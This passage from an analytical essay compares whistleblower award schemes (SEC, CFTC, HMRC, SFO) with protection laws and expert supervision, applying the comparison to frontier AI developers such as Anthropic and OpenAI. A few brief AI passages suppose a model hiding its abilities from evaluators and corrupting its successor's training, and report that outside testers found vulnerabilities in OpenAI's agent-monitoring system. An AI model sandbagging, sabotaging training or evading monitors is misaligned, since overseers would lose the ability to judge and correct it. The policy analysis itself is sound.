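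Awards look most like payment for betrayal when the tipster took part in the wrongdoing. Bradley Birkenfeld, a private banker, told American authorities how the Swiss bank UBS helped clients evade tax. Lockhart recounts that Birkenfeld served two and a half years in prison for abetting tax evasion and received a $104 million award, while the government recovered billions. The award looks outrageous as a prize for good conduct, but American agencies treat it as the price of intelligence, and by that measure it looks cheap. They put the value of the information ahead of the informant's motives.

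The British regulators also worried that the public might resent paying millions to senior staff at financial firms who had done nothing wrong, because these staff already had a duty to be open with their regulators. The SEC's limits on awards to compliance officers, auditors and directors answer part of this objection, but a highly paid trader can still collect an award.

### False reports and entrapment

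The British regulators expected awards to attract opportunists with rumors or public information, who might damage innocent people's reputations. Under American law, anyone who knowingly lies to the SEC loses the award and risks prosecution. The EU directive provides no awards but also requires penalties for knowingly false reports, because people can lie out of a grudge as easily as for money.

These penalties don't apply to someone who sends in a sincere but baseless suspicion. The agency still has to check the tip, which takes longer if the agency has few specialists.

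The regulators also feared entrapment, in which a trader draws others into an insider-dealing conspiracy in order to report them. The SEC's rules remove most of the profit from this. The agency excludes from both the $1 million threshold and the award any sanctions that the tipster has to pay, and any against a company whose liability is based substantially on conduct the tipster directed, planned or initiated. A tipster convicted of a related crime gets nothing. The rules are less likely to apply to someone who only encouraged a scheme that another person designed.

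### Bypassing the company, or waiting

Companies cared most about their internal channels when the SEC wrote its rules in 2010 and 2011. Many had spent heavily on hotlines and compliance staff since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and they feared that employees would take problems straight to the government. Business groups asked the SEC to pay only people who had reported internally first.

The argument for reporting inside the firm is good when the problem is technical, because the people best able to understand a complaint about a pricing model usually work there. They can also fix the model the same week. But they may have built the model themselves, or work for the person who did.

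The SEC refused to make internal reporting compulsory because some employees have good reason to distrust their employer's process. Instead, it tried to make internal reporting attractive. If an employee reports internally and then goes to the SEC within 120 days, up from the proposed 90, the SEC treats the employee as having reported to it on the date of the internal report. The SEC also gave employees credit for what their company finds. Suppose a clerk reports one false trade internally and sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days. If the company investigates, discovers 50 false trades and tells the SEC about all of them, the clerk's award can reflect all 50, whereas going to the SEC alone might have exposed only one.

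This reply addresses incentives well but safety less well. The SEC encourages employees to tell the company first, but since *Digital Realty*, they can use Dodd-Frank's anti-retaliation remedy only if they told the SEC before the company retaliated.

An employee might also delay reporting so that the violation and the award grow. If a breach would bring $12 million in sanctions today, the maximum award is $3.6 million. If the tipster waits until the sanctions reach $24 million, the maximum rises to $7.2 million, but the SEC can reduce the share to 10 percent for unreasonable delay, which leaves $2.4 million. Because the lowest share is a third of the highest, a full cut removes the gain from waiting unless the sanctions more than triple. But the SEC has to recognize the delay and impose the full cut. The tipster also risks losing the award to a colleague who reports first, unless everyone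 else at the firm is too frightened to report.

### How British opinion moved

In 2014 the British government agreed with its regulators that awards should not be an integral part of whistleblowing policy. In 2024 Nick Ephgrave, then director of the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and corruption, was campaigning for them. David Lammy promised in May 2024 that a Labour government would offer "significant financial rewards to whistleblowers." But WilmerHale's *Rewarding Whistleblowers Will Only be Effective as Part of a Wider Package* (2024) notes that neither the party's manifesto nor the new government's first legislative program included the idea.

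Lockhart published the RUSI study that December, after 39 interviews with officials, lawyers, academics, whistleblowers and others in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia. She concluded that North American awards had increased insider reporting, deterred economic crime, strengthened companies' compliance and given whistleblowers access to specialist lawyers. She said these benefits depended on safeguards, and she wanted awards to be part of a system that protects and compensates all whistleblowers. She chose her interviewees for their experience of award programs, and most of the available research came from American data or from experiments. The study is therefore stronger evidence that awards can work in the United States than that they would work elsewhere.

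The law firm Ashurst reported that Ephgrave called the case for reform "unanswerable" at the study's launch and wanted to stop a "brain drain" of intelligence to the United States. In *International Whistleblower Reward Programmes* (2023), the campaign group WBUK had counted more than 783 British tips to the SEC since 2011. It found that large awards attracted British tipsters, but so did anonymity, protection against retaliation and confidence that somebody would act on their tips. Britain might therefore stop some of the brain drain by improving its protections and following up on more tips.

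Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), was the first to change course. It could already pay informants, but Mondaq's *Budget 2025 HMRC whistleblower scheme a welcome change* puts its payments for the 2024 tax year at £852,000, while the American tax authority paid about $124 million over roughly the same period. HMRC's Strengthened Reward Scheme, now in operation, offers 15 to 30 percent of the tax it collects if a tip brings in at least £1.5 million, so the smallest qualifying case could earn £225,000 to £450,000. HMRC's *Reporting serious tax avoidance or evasion* excludes penalties and interest from the calculation and leaves every reward to the agency's discretion. That discretion makes the offer less persuasive to someone risking a career. Tax Adviser's *Cash for information* (2026) warns of opportunistic reports and strain on HMRC's staff, much as the financial regulators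 had in 2014.

The SFO's scheme is still a proposal. According to the Law Gazette, Jonathan Fisher, a senior barrister who reviewed fraud law for the government, recommended awards and two new offenses, knowingly filing a false report and harassing a whistleblower. The government opened a consultation on October 12, 2026, and will take responses until January 8, 2027. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Whistleblowing* (2026) asks about both employment protections and awards, so ministers are treating them as parts of one reform.

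Lawyers are divided over the plan to pay whistleblowers. Several criticized it in October, but Hodge (2026), in *Corporate crime lawyers support UK proposals to pay whistleblowers*, reported in late November that white-collar crime specialists considered it a significant and "inevitable" step. Few people may ever collect a reward, because the SFO opened only eight new investigations in 2024–25, according to Hogan Lovells. The regulators' old objection that rewards would benefit only a tiny minority therefore still applies.

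### Why drafters of AI laws have preferred protection

An SEC-style award is a share of the fines collected, up to 30 percent, so it pays nothing when an AI developer releases a dangerous model without breaking any law. A protection law can still get an employee reinstated if they are fired for reporting the release. Protect, a British whistleblowing charity, says that rewards make sense only where authorities impose and collect substantial fines, and that most people who call its advice line are not in that position.

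Legislators can also ban retaliation before they settle what AI developers must do, who will supervise them or how large the fines should be. The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act, for example, would protect employees who report some dangers that break no existing law. Courts and labor agencies already handle retaliation disputes. They have to decide whether the employee reasonably believed the danger was real and whether the company retaliated because of the report, which usually takes less technical knowledge than deciding whether the danger was real.

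Protection that requires only a reasonable belief suits risks that specialists disagree about. Suppose a researcher thinks test results show that a model is hiding its abilities from evaluators, while two colleagues blame a faulty test. An award program would pay the researcher only if the researcher was right and somebody paid a large enough fine. Protection can cover the researcher even if later tests support the colleagues. A researcher who has to be right has reason to wait for more evidence, and by then the company may have released the model.

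The remedy still has to match what AI employees stand to lose. If $1.5 million of the engineer's possible $2 million loss is in company shares, and the law restores lost pay but not shares, the engineer would recover only 25 percent of the loss even if certain to win in court. Unless the law also discouraged retaliation, it would be worth less to this engineer than a one-in-ten chance of a $3.6 million award.

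## The view that insiders cannot stand in for expert supervisors

Awards and protection laws both aim to get more insiders to speak up. Some people doubt that even a large number of tips would give a supervisor what it needs. In AI, these skeptics argue that outsiders need skilled staff and standing access to the companies. They rarely argue against whistleblowing itself, but much of the case against relying on tips follows from their reasons.

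### Tips come late

An agency gets a tip only after an employee has seen something, become convinced that it is wrong and decided to risk reporting it. A Volkswagen employee told regulators about the company's emissions-cheating software only after it was in millions of vehicles. In finance, a late tip can still be very valuable because a court can order the firm to repay its victims, but a court order cannot get back an AI model that thieves have copied.

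Awards can make the delay worse. The SEC accepts tips about violations that are about to occur, but a firm that stops in time usually owes little in penalties, so an employee who prevents a violation will tend to earn less than one who reports it afterward.

Until recently, outsiders often tested an AI model only when it was finished, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise earlier, while the developer's own staff are using the model. For example, a model with goals its developers did not intend might try to corrupt the training of its successor. Apollo objects to late testing, and an engineer on the training run could well notice trouble before any outside tester. But the engineer must then decide to report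 it, whereas an evaluator who already works in the building can start asking questions the same week.

### Tips come from where people will talk

Suppose a regulator oversees 200 firms. In 100 of them, people speak freely. Ten of these firms have a serious breach, and half of those breaches produce a tip. In the other 100, managers punish dissent. Thirty of these firms have a serious breach, and only one breach in 50 produces a tip. The regulator can expect five tips from the first group and 0.6 from the second. Almost 90% of the tips come from the group with a quarter of the breaches, so a regulator that uses tips to decide where to send its examiners will mostly visit firms in the safer group.

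These numbers are invented, but employees probably are more afraid to report where there is more misconduct, because managers with something to hide have more reason to punish people who talk. Personal circumstances also affect who reports. Someone who has already resigned has less to lose by reporting than a specialist with millions in unsold shares, who may work on the more dangerous system.

Supporters of awards can rightly answer that finding five breaches is better than finding none. The five tips do harm only if the regulator takes them as a guide to where the other 35 breaches are. To avoid that mistake, the regulator has to inspect some firms that nobody has complained about, using staff skilled enough to find any breaches there.

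### Tips describe broken rules

Most tips report that someone broke a rule or a promise. A supervisor also has to judge whether the rule was good enough, because a firm can fully comply with an inadequate rule.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, did this kind of work on a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence for it inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of people who used the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. More fundamentally, METR objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI could speed up research substantially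 before automating it fully.

An employee might have caught and reported the miscounted answer. The other faults broke no obvious rule, and only someone who knew how such surveys mislead could have spotted them.

In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than double. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the company was less certain in a private version that METR also read, and allowed that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated from one of the company's indicators that the acceleration was about 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anyone with both versions could have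 leaked the difference between them, but only someone who understood the indicator could have judged whether it mattered.

AI insiders are often specialists, and many could explain why a safety test is too weak. But they don't always agree, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. In informal polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, while METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The two figures measure different things, but an agency that received only the first, from a sincere and well-placed employee, could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

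### What silence proves

An agency that relies on tips will be tempted to take a lack of tips as a sign that nothing is wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how far that inference is justified.

Suppose that 20 of 100 firms have a serious breach and, for now, that nobody sends a false tip. If half of the breaches produce a tip, the agency hears about ten firms. Ten of the other 90 also have a breach, so the chance of a breach at a firm with no tip is about 11 percent. If only a tenth of breaches produce a tip, 18 of the 98 firms with no tip have a breach, or about 18 percent. The absence of a tip then lowers the agency's estimate from 20 percent by less than two percentage points.

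In general, if *b* is the chance of a breach beforehand and *t* is the chance that a breach produces a tip, the chance of a breach given silence is

b(1 − t) / [b(1 − t) + (1 − b)].

| Share of serious breaches that produce a tip | Chance of a breach at a silent firm, starting from 20% |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 80% | 5% |
| 90% | 2% |

The middle rows roughly match the earlier example of 20 insiders who each have a 3 percent chance of reporting. About 46 percent of breaches produce a tip if the insiders decide independently, but only about 10 percent do if insiders are willing to report in just one firm in ten.

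The agency can't tell from its tips what share of breaches is reported. Two tips from 100 firms could mean four breaches with half of them reported, or 20 breaches with a tenth of them reported. To find out which, it would have to inspect a random sample of the firms with no tips thoroughly and count the breaches. False tips weaken the inference further. If 10 percent of firms in breach and 5 percent of innocent firms produce a tip, the absence of a tip lowers the chance of a breach only from 20 percent to about 19 percent.

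The same formula applies to weak examiners. If an inspection finds only 5 percent of breaches, a clean report lowers the chance of a breach from 20 to about 19 percent, which is less reassurance than the agency gets from silence in either of the worked cases. An inspection that finds 80 percent of breaches lowers it to about 5 percent. The argument from silence is therefore a good reason to want expert inspection, but it doesn't justify preferring inspection by people who can't understand what they see.

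### Skilled staff, resident evaluators and auditors

The most direct remedy is to hire people who understand the technology. They would help the agency assess everything it receives, including tips. Without them, it can misread even a correct warning, as the SEC did with Bernard Madoff's fraud. Pay is the obvious difficulty, because an agency with $200,000 a year to spend on an examiner would have to attract people like the engineer in the earlier example, who had $2 million in shares and future pay at stake. Even skilled examiners would also lack access to information the company withholds.

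Some members of Congress want to put officials inside AI companies. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced the plan for the SAFE AI Act in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The bill would require frontier developers to provide safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop a dangerous model. The news site Transformer (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the discussion draft would also place government evaluators inside these companies. The bill is not yet law, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

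Banking has long used resident examiners, with mixed results. Even on site, examiners can depend on what the bank chooses to send them. In 2012 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had dozens of examiners at JPMorgan Chase while the bank's traders in London ran up losses of about $6 billion. The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2013) found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* that the bank had left the portfolio's results out of its regular reports to the agency.

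Outside auditors are closer to becoming routine. Six companies agreed to hire them by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). They did so under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. An Illinois law, SB 315, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

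An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to avoid offending it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes a draft bill from Anthropic that partly addresses this problem. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That rule would stop a company from paying for a particular finding, but an evaluator who hopes for next year's contract may still soften one. Evaluators would have to report certain imminent risks within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, so a danger they noticed in the first week could go unreported until the assessment ended.

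### What METR saw at Anthropic

The most ambitious alternative gives independent evaluators nearly the access of an employee. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised this in September 2026 and compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's aim as closing the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems (the technical gap). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment.

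METR spent eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, assessing how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Its staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on training, computing power, headcount and the scores of unreleased models. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration.

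No single tip could have supplied this estimate, which drew on many kinds of data. The scores of unreleased models mattered because they made a lasting change look more likely than a one-time jump. Outside experts with access can also find problems that employees can't report because nobody inside knows about them. Bot Mutiny reported that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors internal AI agents at OpenAI, another leading developer, during a three-week exercise there.

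Anthropic still controlled much of what happened to the evidence. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details could help other developers go faster. METR could still share its main conclusions and reveal that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, pointed out that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the acceleration will continue.

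METR had seen the redacted material, but there was other information it never saw. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached a conclusion on the subject, so nobody outside the company knows what the check would have found.

Public authorities are no better placed. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full report in November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on December 4 but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. Confidential disclosure would address the concern about competitors, so the company's stated reason is much weaker against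 this request.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR can check Anthropic, arguing that it has too few staff, too many social ties to AI companies, and no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR's own disclosures support part of this. One member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access. However, METR did criticize the redactions, and it had told the public that the February evidence was inadequate. The objection about authority is harder to answer because METR, unlike a bank supervisor, depends on the company's permission.

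Other companies may offer less. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise in September, and the company signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman pledged.

### Insiders can tell an auditor what is missing

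Supporters of tips can reasonably reply that an evaluator who receives a thousand documents may not know that the important one is missing, but the person who wrote it does. An employee who knows how Anthropic divides its computing power could say whether the dropped check was worth fighting for. At JPMorgan, one message from someone in London about the missing results might have helped the examiners more than another month of reading reports.

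Such a tip can be very short. The employee only needs to tell a skilled person which file to request or which colleague to interview, without proving a violation or explaining the technology. This suits METR well, because two and a half people working for eleven weeks amounts to only about half a year of one person's time.

An evaluator can also learn more from employees' silence by asking them directly about breaches. Suppose the probability of a breach is 20 percent, and asking raises the chance that somebody reveals an existing breach from 10 to 50 percent. Hearing nothing then lowers the probability of a breach to 11 percent instead of 18. Employees may answer a visiting specialist more readily than they would write to a government agency, particularly if they aren't sure that what they have seen is wrong.

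Insiders who talk to a private evaluator may also be taking a greater legal risk than they realize. The evaluator is not a public authority, so a law that protects only reports to the government might not cover the conversation. The evaluator may be unable to publish what it learns or make the company hand over missing documents. A government evaluator with legal power to demand them could do more with the same hint.

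## What tipsters have given the SEC and CFTC

The SEC and CFTC have together awarded about $3 billion for tips since 2012, so claims about how insiders can help a supervisor can be tested against a long record. Both agencies publish yearly totals and short accounts of what some recipients did. The totals depend heavily on when officials finish deciding claims. The accounts are more useful for judging expertise, because some describe the help in enough detail to classify it as access, interpretation or attention.

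### Yearly totals at the SEC

The SEC's fiscal year ends on September 30. The table's award figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the agency's reports, including its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). The tip counts for 2023 and 2024 come from Law360's *A Look At SEC, CFTC's Record Year For Whistleblower Awards* (2024). The last row comes from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026), which draws on the report the SEC issued on November 16, 2026.

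| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Recipients | Tips received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About $600 million | 68 | 18,354 |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | 24,980 |
| 2025 | Over $60 million | 48 | About 27,000 |
| 2026 | Over $158 million | 65 | — |

The last column overstates the growth in tips, because two people sent thousands of them each year. Everyone else sent the SEC about 11,000 tips in both 2023 and 2024, according to Carlton Fields' *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, and about 15,000 in 2025.

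A few very large awards also distort the totals. NAVEX's *Two Individuals Distorted the SEC Office of the Whistleblower Report* points out that one person received $279 million in 2023. In 2024, two people shared about $98 million. Without that award, the 2024 total would have been about $157 million, almost the same as in 2026. The number of recipients is a steadier guide to how many people gave useful information, and it was higher in 2026 than in either of the previous two years. This count is slightly inflated because the SEC counts a person twice if they win awards in two orders.

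Few tips end in an award. In 2024 the SEC gave an award to about one person for every 230 tips it received, not counting those from the two prolific senders. The true rate is probably somewhat higher, because the recipients had sent their tips years earlier, when fewer people sent them.

### Why awards lag behind cases

The SEC decides on an award only after the case has ended, sometimes years later. Lawyers in its whistleblower office ask the investigators for declarations about what each claimant contributed. Two other groups of lawyers review the office's recommendation before the claimant receives a preliminary answer. In fiscal 2024 the SEC received 396 applications and 49 requests to reconsider, and issued 163 final orders.

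Even after granting an award, the SEC may not pay it until a later year. In fiscal 2025 it awarded just over $60 million, the least of any year in the table, but paid out about $170 million because it was also paying awards from earlier years. That payout was more than the SEC awarded in 2026. The amount it still owed whistleblowers fell by about $105 million in fiscal 2025.

For the same reason, comparing a year's awards with the same year's cases makes little sense. In fiscal 2026, the SEC filed 348 enforcement actions and obtained orders for $1.095 billion (SEC 2026). Awards of $158 million, at 10 to 30 percent of what the agency collected, imply collections of between about $530 million and $1.6 billion. Many of those awards were for cases from earlier years, so the figures don't show that tips led to half or all of the year's enforcement.

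The lag also makes a short run of denials hard to interpret. The SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026, from October to December 2025. It was only the second time since 2016 that the agency had granted no awards in those three months, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*. But a government shutdown had sent most of the agency's staff home for nearly half of the quarter, and the SEC had already issued 82 preliminary determinations recommending awards during fiscal 2025. The denials were therefore weak evidence of a change in policy, even after the low total for 2025. By September 2026, the SEC had made 65 awards.

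Smoak still thinks the SEC has become stingier. The average award fell from about $5.4 million in 2024 to $2.4 million in 2026, but smaller cases could also explain the drop. The SEC removes the award percentage from its public orders, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

Denials are common even in good years. The SEC turned down 275 people in fiscal 2025, almost six for every one it paid. Some people apply for awards in cases they had nothing to do with. The SEC barred five people from the program that year for repeatedly filing frivolous claims. Other claimants had sent information only after the agency asked for it, or had never sent it to the SEC.

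One of the usual reasons for denying an award is that the enforcement staff never received the information or did not use it. This reason deserves more suspicion because it covers good tips that officials misunderstood as well as worthless ones. The SEC does not publish how many denials were of each kind.

### A lean year and a large one at the CFTC

The CFTC's totals have swung even more widely. In fiscal 2024, the CFTC (2024) granted 15 award applications worth over $42 million, about 26 percent of the $162 million that it and other authorities had collected in those cases. Schmitt (2026) reported in *CFTC Whistleblower Awards See Significant Decline in FY2025* that the agency approved two awards totaling $4.6 million the next year.

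Tips had barely fallen, from 1,744 to 1,697, and the fund that pays the awards held about $213 million, so a shortage of information or money does not explain the drop. Kohn, the whistleblower lawyer, told Schmitt that the program was "in crisis" and blamed a failure to process cases.

Awards recovered in fiscal 2026. In June the CFTC announced more than $8 million for five people who had reported a fraudulent scheme, according to Mondo Visione's *CFTC Grants Five Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $8M* (2026). On September 14, Newsroom America carried a second announcement, which covered ten awards worth over $150 million that the agency had decided since July. Nine days later, *CFTC Grants 15 Whistleblower Awards Totaling Over $158 Million* (Fuson, 2026) gave a higher figure, which almost certainly adds the June awards to the ten later ones. The CFTC's running total rose by about $160 million,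 from more than $430 million in June to more than $590 million in late November, which is too little to include a separate $158 million on top of the $150 million.

By coincidence, the SEC's awards for all of fiscal 2026 also totaled just over $158 million. The CFTC's running total had been about $390 million when that year began, so it awarded roughly $190 million in 12 months, more than the SEC did, although the SEC received many times as many tips.

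The large CFTC awards were probably near the bottom of the permitted range. Sanctions in cases linked to awards rose from $3.7 billion to $5.1 billion between June and November, according to the agency's June announcement and Constantine LLP's *CFTC Issues $11M in Awards to 14 Whistleblowers* (2026). Awards of $160 million are about 11 percent of that $1.4 billion increase. This estimate is rough because the figures are rounded, and the percentage would be higher if the CFTC has not collected all of the money.

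The CFTC announced its latest awards, more than $11 million for 14 people, on November 23, 2026, in fiscal 2027. The head of its whistleblower office said the 14 had "distinguished themselves from dozens of other witnesses to the defendants' wrongdoing," according to Claims Journal's *CFTC Awards Multiple Whistleblowers Over $11 Million for Tips* (2026). The agency did not identify them, so outsiders cannot tell how many were employees and how many were victims.

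Awards reflect only part of what the CFTC gets from tips. Schmitt reported that whistleblowers were involved in 30 percent of the agency's open investigations in fiscal 2025. A year earlier, the agency had put their share of its "enforcement matters" at about 42 percent. The two figures may cover different sets of cases, so the share may not have fallen. Involvement also doesn't mean that a tip started the investigation, since the 30 percent could include cases where a whistleblower sent one document to a team already at work.

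Most of these tips had little to do with the technical gap. Fraud, including Ponzi schemes and crypto scams, accounted for 73 percent of the CFTC's tips in 2025. The typical complaint was about false promises of high returns and customers who could not withdraw their money. An official needs no special training to understand such a complaint, although tracing the money may be difficult. Another 16 percent concerned breaches of recordkeeping, registration and reporting rules. Only 11 percent concerned false statements and trading abuses such as spoofing, in which a trader places orders and cancels them to mislead others about demand.

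The SEC received a different mix of tips. In 2025, 28 percent were filed under manipulation and 27 percent under fraudulent offerings, while 11 percent were filed under company accounts and disclosures. Tipsters chose these categories themselves, and some probably chose the wrong ones.

### Sorting the help

It is hard to learn from the award orders what tipsters told officials. The CFTC's *Order Determining Whistleblower Award Claims* (2025) covers five people's claims in one case, but the agency blacked out their names, the name of the case and the size of the sanction. The SEC redacts its orders in much the same way. The redactions protect people who might otherwise lose their careers, but they also prevent researchers from comparing a tip with the evidence in the case it led to.

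The agencies' summaries are short but more informative. The table below uses four examples from the SEC's report for fiscal 2025, two from the CFTC's report for 2024, and two from CFTC announcements, including one from September 2023 (CFTC, 2023).

| Award | What the tipster supplied | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| SEC, about $2 million | A warning of a possible investment fraud still under way, which led staff to open a case | Attention |
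| SEC, about $12 million | Leads, over numerous meetings, that widened an existing investigation and the charges | Attention |
| SEC, over $4.5 million | Facts about an employer's misrepresentations, from tipsters who worked together | Access |
| SEC, no payment yet | An explanation of complicated transactions, plus the names of key witnesses and documents | Interpretation and attention |
| CFTC, over $8 million | Evidence of the tipster's own intent, and observations of clients, co-workers and senior leaders, which led several regulators to open cases | Access and attention |
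| CFTC, over $4.5 million | An outsider's observations, specific enough for staff to confirm which company was responsible | Attention |
| CFTC, part of over $15 million | An interpretation of key evidence, and new lines of inquiry | Interpretation and attention |
| CFTC, over $300,000 | A precise tip that opened a case, then more evidence and help interpreting it | All three |

Seven of the eight tipsters told officials where to look. These examples cannot establish how common each kind of help is, because the agencies chose which awards to publicize, but a fuller SEC count shows a similar pattern. Of the SEC's 47 award recipients in fiscal 2024, 27 caused the agency to open an investigation or examination, and the other 20 contributed significantly to an investigation already open.

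Sometimes tipsters learned what to look for from the agency's earlier cases. One person received $1.5 million for reporting possible wrongdoing after learning that the SEC had brought a case against another firm over similar conduct. Such tips build on what officials already understand, and they would be rarer under a supervisor that had never recognized the problem.

A useful tip is worth less if it comes late. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 because the tipsters had unreasonably delayed reporting, up from three in 2024. The CFTC cut another award to about $250,000 for the same reason, although it had opened the case because of the tip and the tipster had helped throughout.

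The $8 million award is the clearest example of access. The tipster had taken part in the misconduct and could testify about their own intent, which often determines whether a bad trade was a fraud or a mistake. An examiner with every trading record might still have had to guess at that intent. The CFTC said the tipster would have made its case far stronger at trial. That year, the agency also awarded over $4 million to an insider who reported violations that it said would have been difficult to detect without inside knowledge.

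There is less evidence that tipsters improved officials' understanding. In the September 2023 announcement, the CFTC said that one recipient had "interpreted key evidence" and helped staff find "new and productive lines of inquiry." The SEC's award rule uses almost the same phrases as examples of help. Officials have reason to borrow language that justifies an award's size, and the CFTC did not say what the evidence was or why its staff needed help with it.

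The SEC's account of the complicated transactions is more specific, but the tipster saved staff time, which suggests that investigators might have worked out the transactions alone, only more slowly. The CFTC likewise credited the recipient of the $300,000 award with conserving its resources. Both cases are good evidence that insiders can help competent investigators work faster, but they are far from showing that insiders can make up for a lack of competence.

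### Insiders and outsiders

Much of the information the agencies pay for comes from outside the firm. About 38 percent of the SEC's 47 award recipients in fiscal 2024, or about 18 people, were outsiders, a category that includes investors, competitors and market observers. Ten awards rested at least partly on the tipster's own analysis, and the other 37 on facts alone. Even if everyone who supplied analysis was an outsider, at least eight outsiders were paid for facts alone.

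The CFTC's report for 2024 gives no percentage but describes 13 recipients. Four worked for the company they reported, and at least six did not. Five of those six were victims of fraud, and the other was the market participant who received over $4.5 million. According to the CFTC, others had known of or suspected the misconduct in that case, but only this person came forward voluntarily, which suggests that outsiders can be as reluctant to report as employees.

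The largest award in the CFTC's report, over $18 million, went to someone who combined information from nonpublic sources with an analysis of public information. It made up more than 40 percent of the money the agency awarded that year. The public information had been available to the CFTC's staff too, so they had lacked the attention or skill to see what it meant. An agency could make up for that by hiring better analysts or paying outside ones.

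Insiders and outsiders can also complement each other. In one case that the SEC described in 2024, two or more people submitted a joint analysis that led staff to open an investigation. Another person with independent knowledge then told staff about another issue, which helped increase the sanctions. The tipsters' awards totaled more than $1 million.

Two of the four insiders in the CFTC's report had compliance or audit duties and qualified for awards only because their companies failed to act on an internal report. One was the first compliance officer to receive a CFTC award, about ten years after the program's first payment.

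At least one SEC award, of more than $37 million, went to an employee who kept raising a problem internally until the company investigated and reported itself to the agency. The company had done some of the technical work before the SEC opened its own case, and the employee also helped the agency's staff.

### What officials would have found alone

Award records cover only successful tips. They leave out tips that officials investigated for a year without finding anything, and good tips that officials misread, so they make the average tip look better than it is. They also leave out tips that helped examiners without leading to a fine, which has the opposite effect.

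It is also unclear how much difference a successful tip made. In 2024, tips from 27 people opened cases at the SEC. If each person's tip led to a separate case and the agency would have found 5 percent of those cases by itself, the tips produced about 26 additional cases. If it would have found half, they produced 13 or 14. Nobody has recorded what would have happened without the tips. The investigators could make the best guess, but they have worked with the tipsters for years, which may bias their judgment.

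A list of frauds is more useful than a list of awards for learning what officials find on their own. Dyck, Morse and Zingales compiled one for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). It covers 216 alleged frauds at American companies with more than $750 million in assets, from 1996 to 2004. They drew the cases mainly from shareholder lawsuits, screened out frivolous suits, and traced who first revealed each fraud.

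Employees revealed about 17 percent of the frauds, about as many as auditors (10 percent) and the SEC (7 percent) combined, although few employees had any prospect of an award at the time. This strongly supports the claim that people inside a firm notice things that its auditors and regulators miss. But more than four-fifths of the frauds came to light in other ways, including about 13 percent through the news media, which weakens the case for relying on employees alone.

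The 17 percent is not comparable with the 62 percent of SEC recipients who were insiders. The SEC's figure leaves out frauds that its staff or an auditor discovered without help, because those produce no award. Dyck, Morse and Zingales included such frauds, but they too could study only frauds that somebody had revealed. Their sample consists of large companies, where many employees may know about a fraud, and leaves out the small investment scams about which the CFTC receives many tips.

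Regulators of particular industries revealed about 13 percent of the frauds, nearly twice the SEC's share. They presumably knew their industries better than a general securities regulator could, which fits the skeptics' case for expert supervisors. But many of them routinely received detailed information from firms, and access to that information may explain as much of their success as expertise does.

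## Whether money brings more tips, better tips and less wrongdoing

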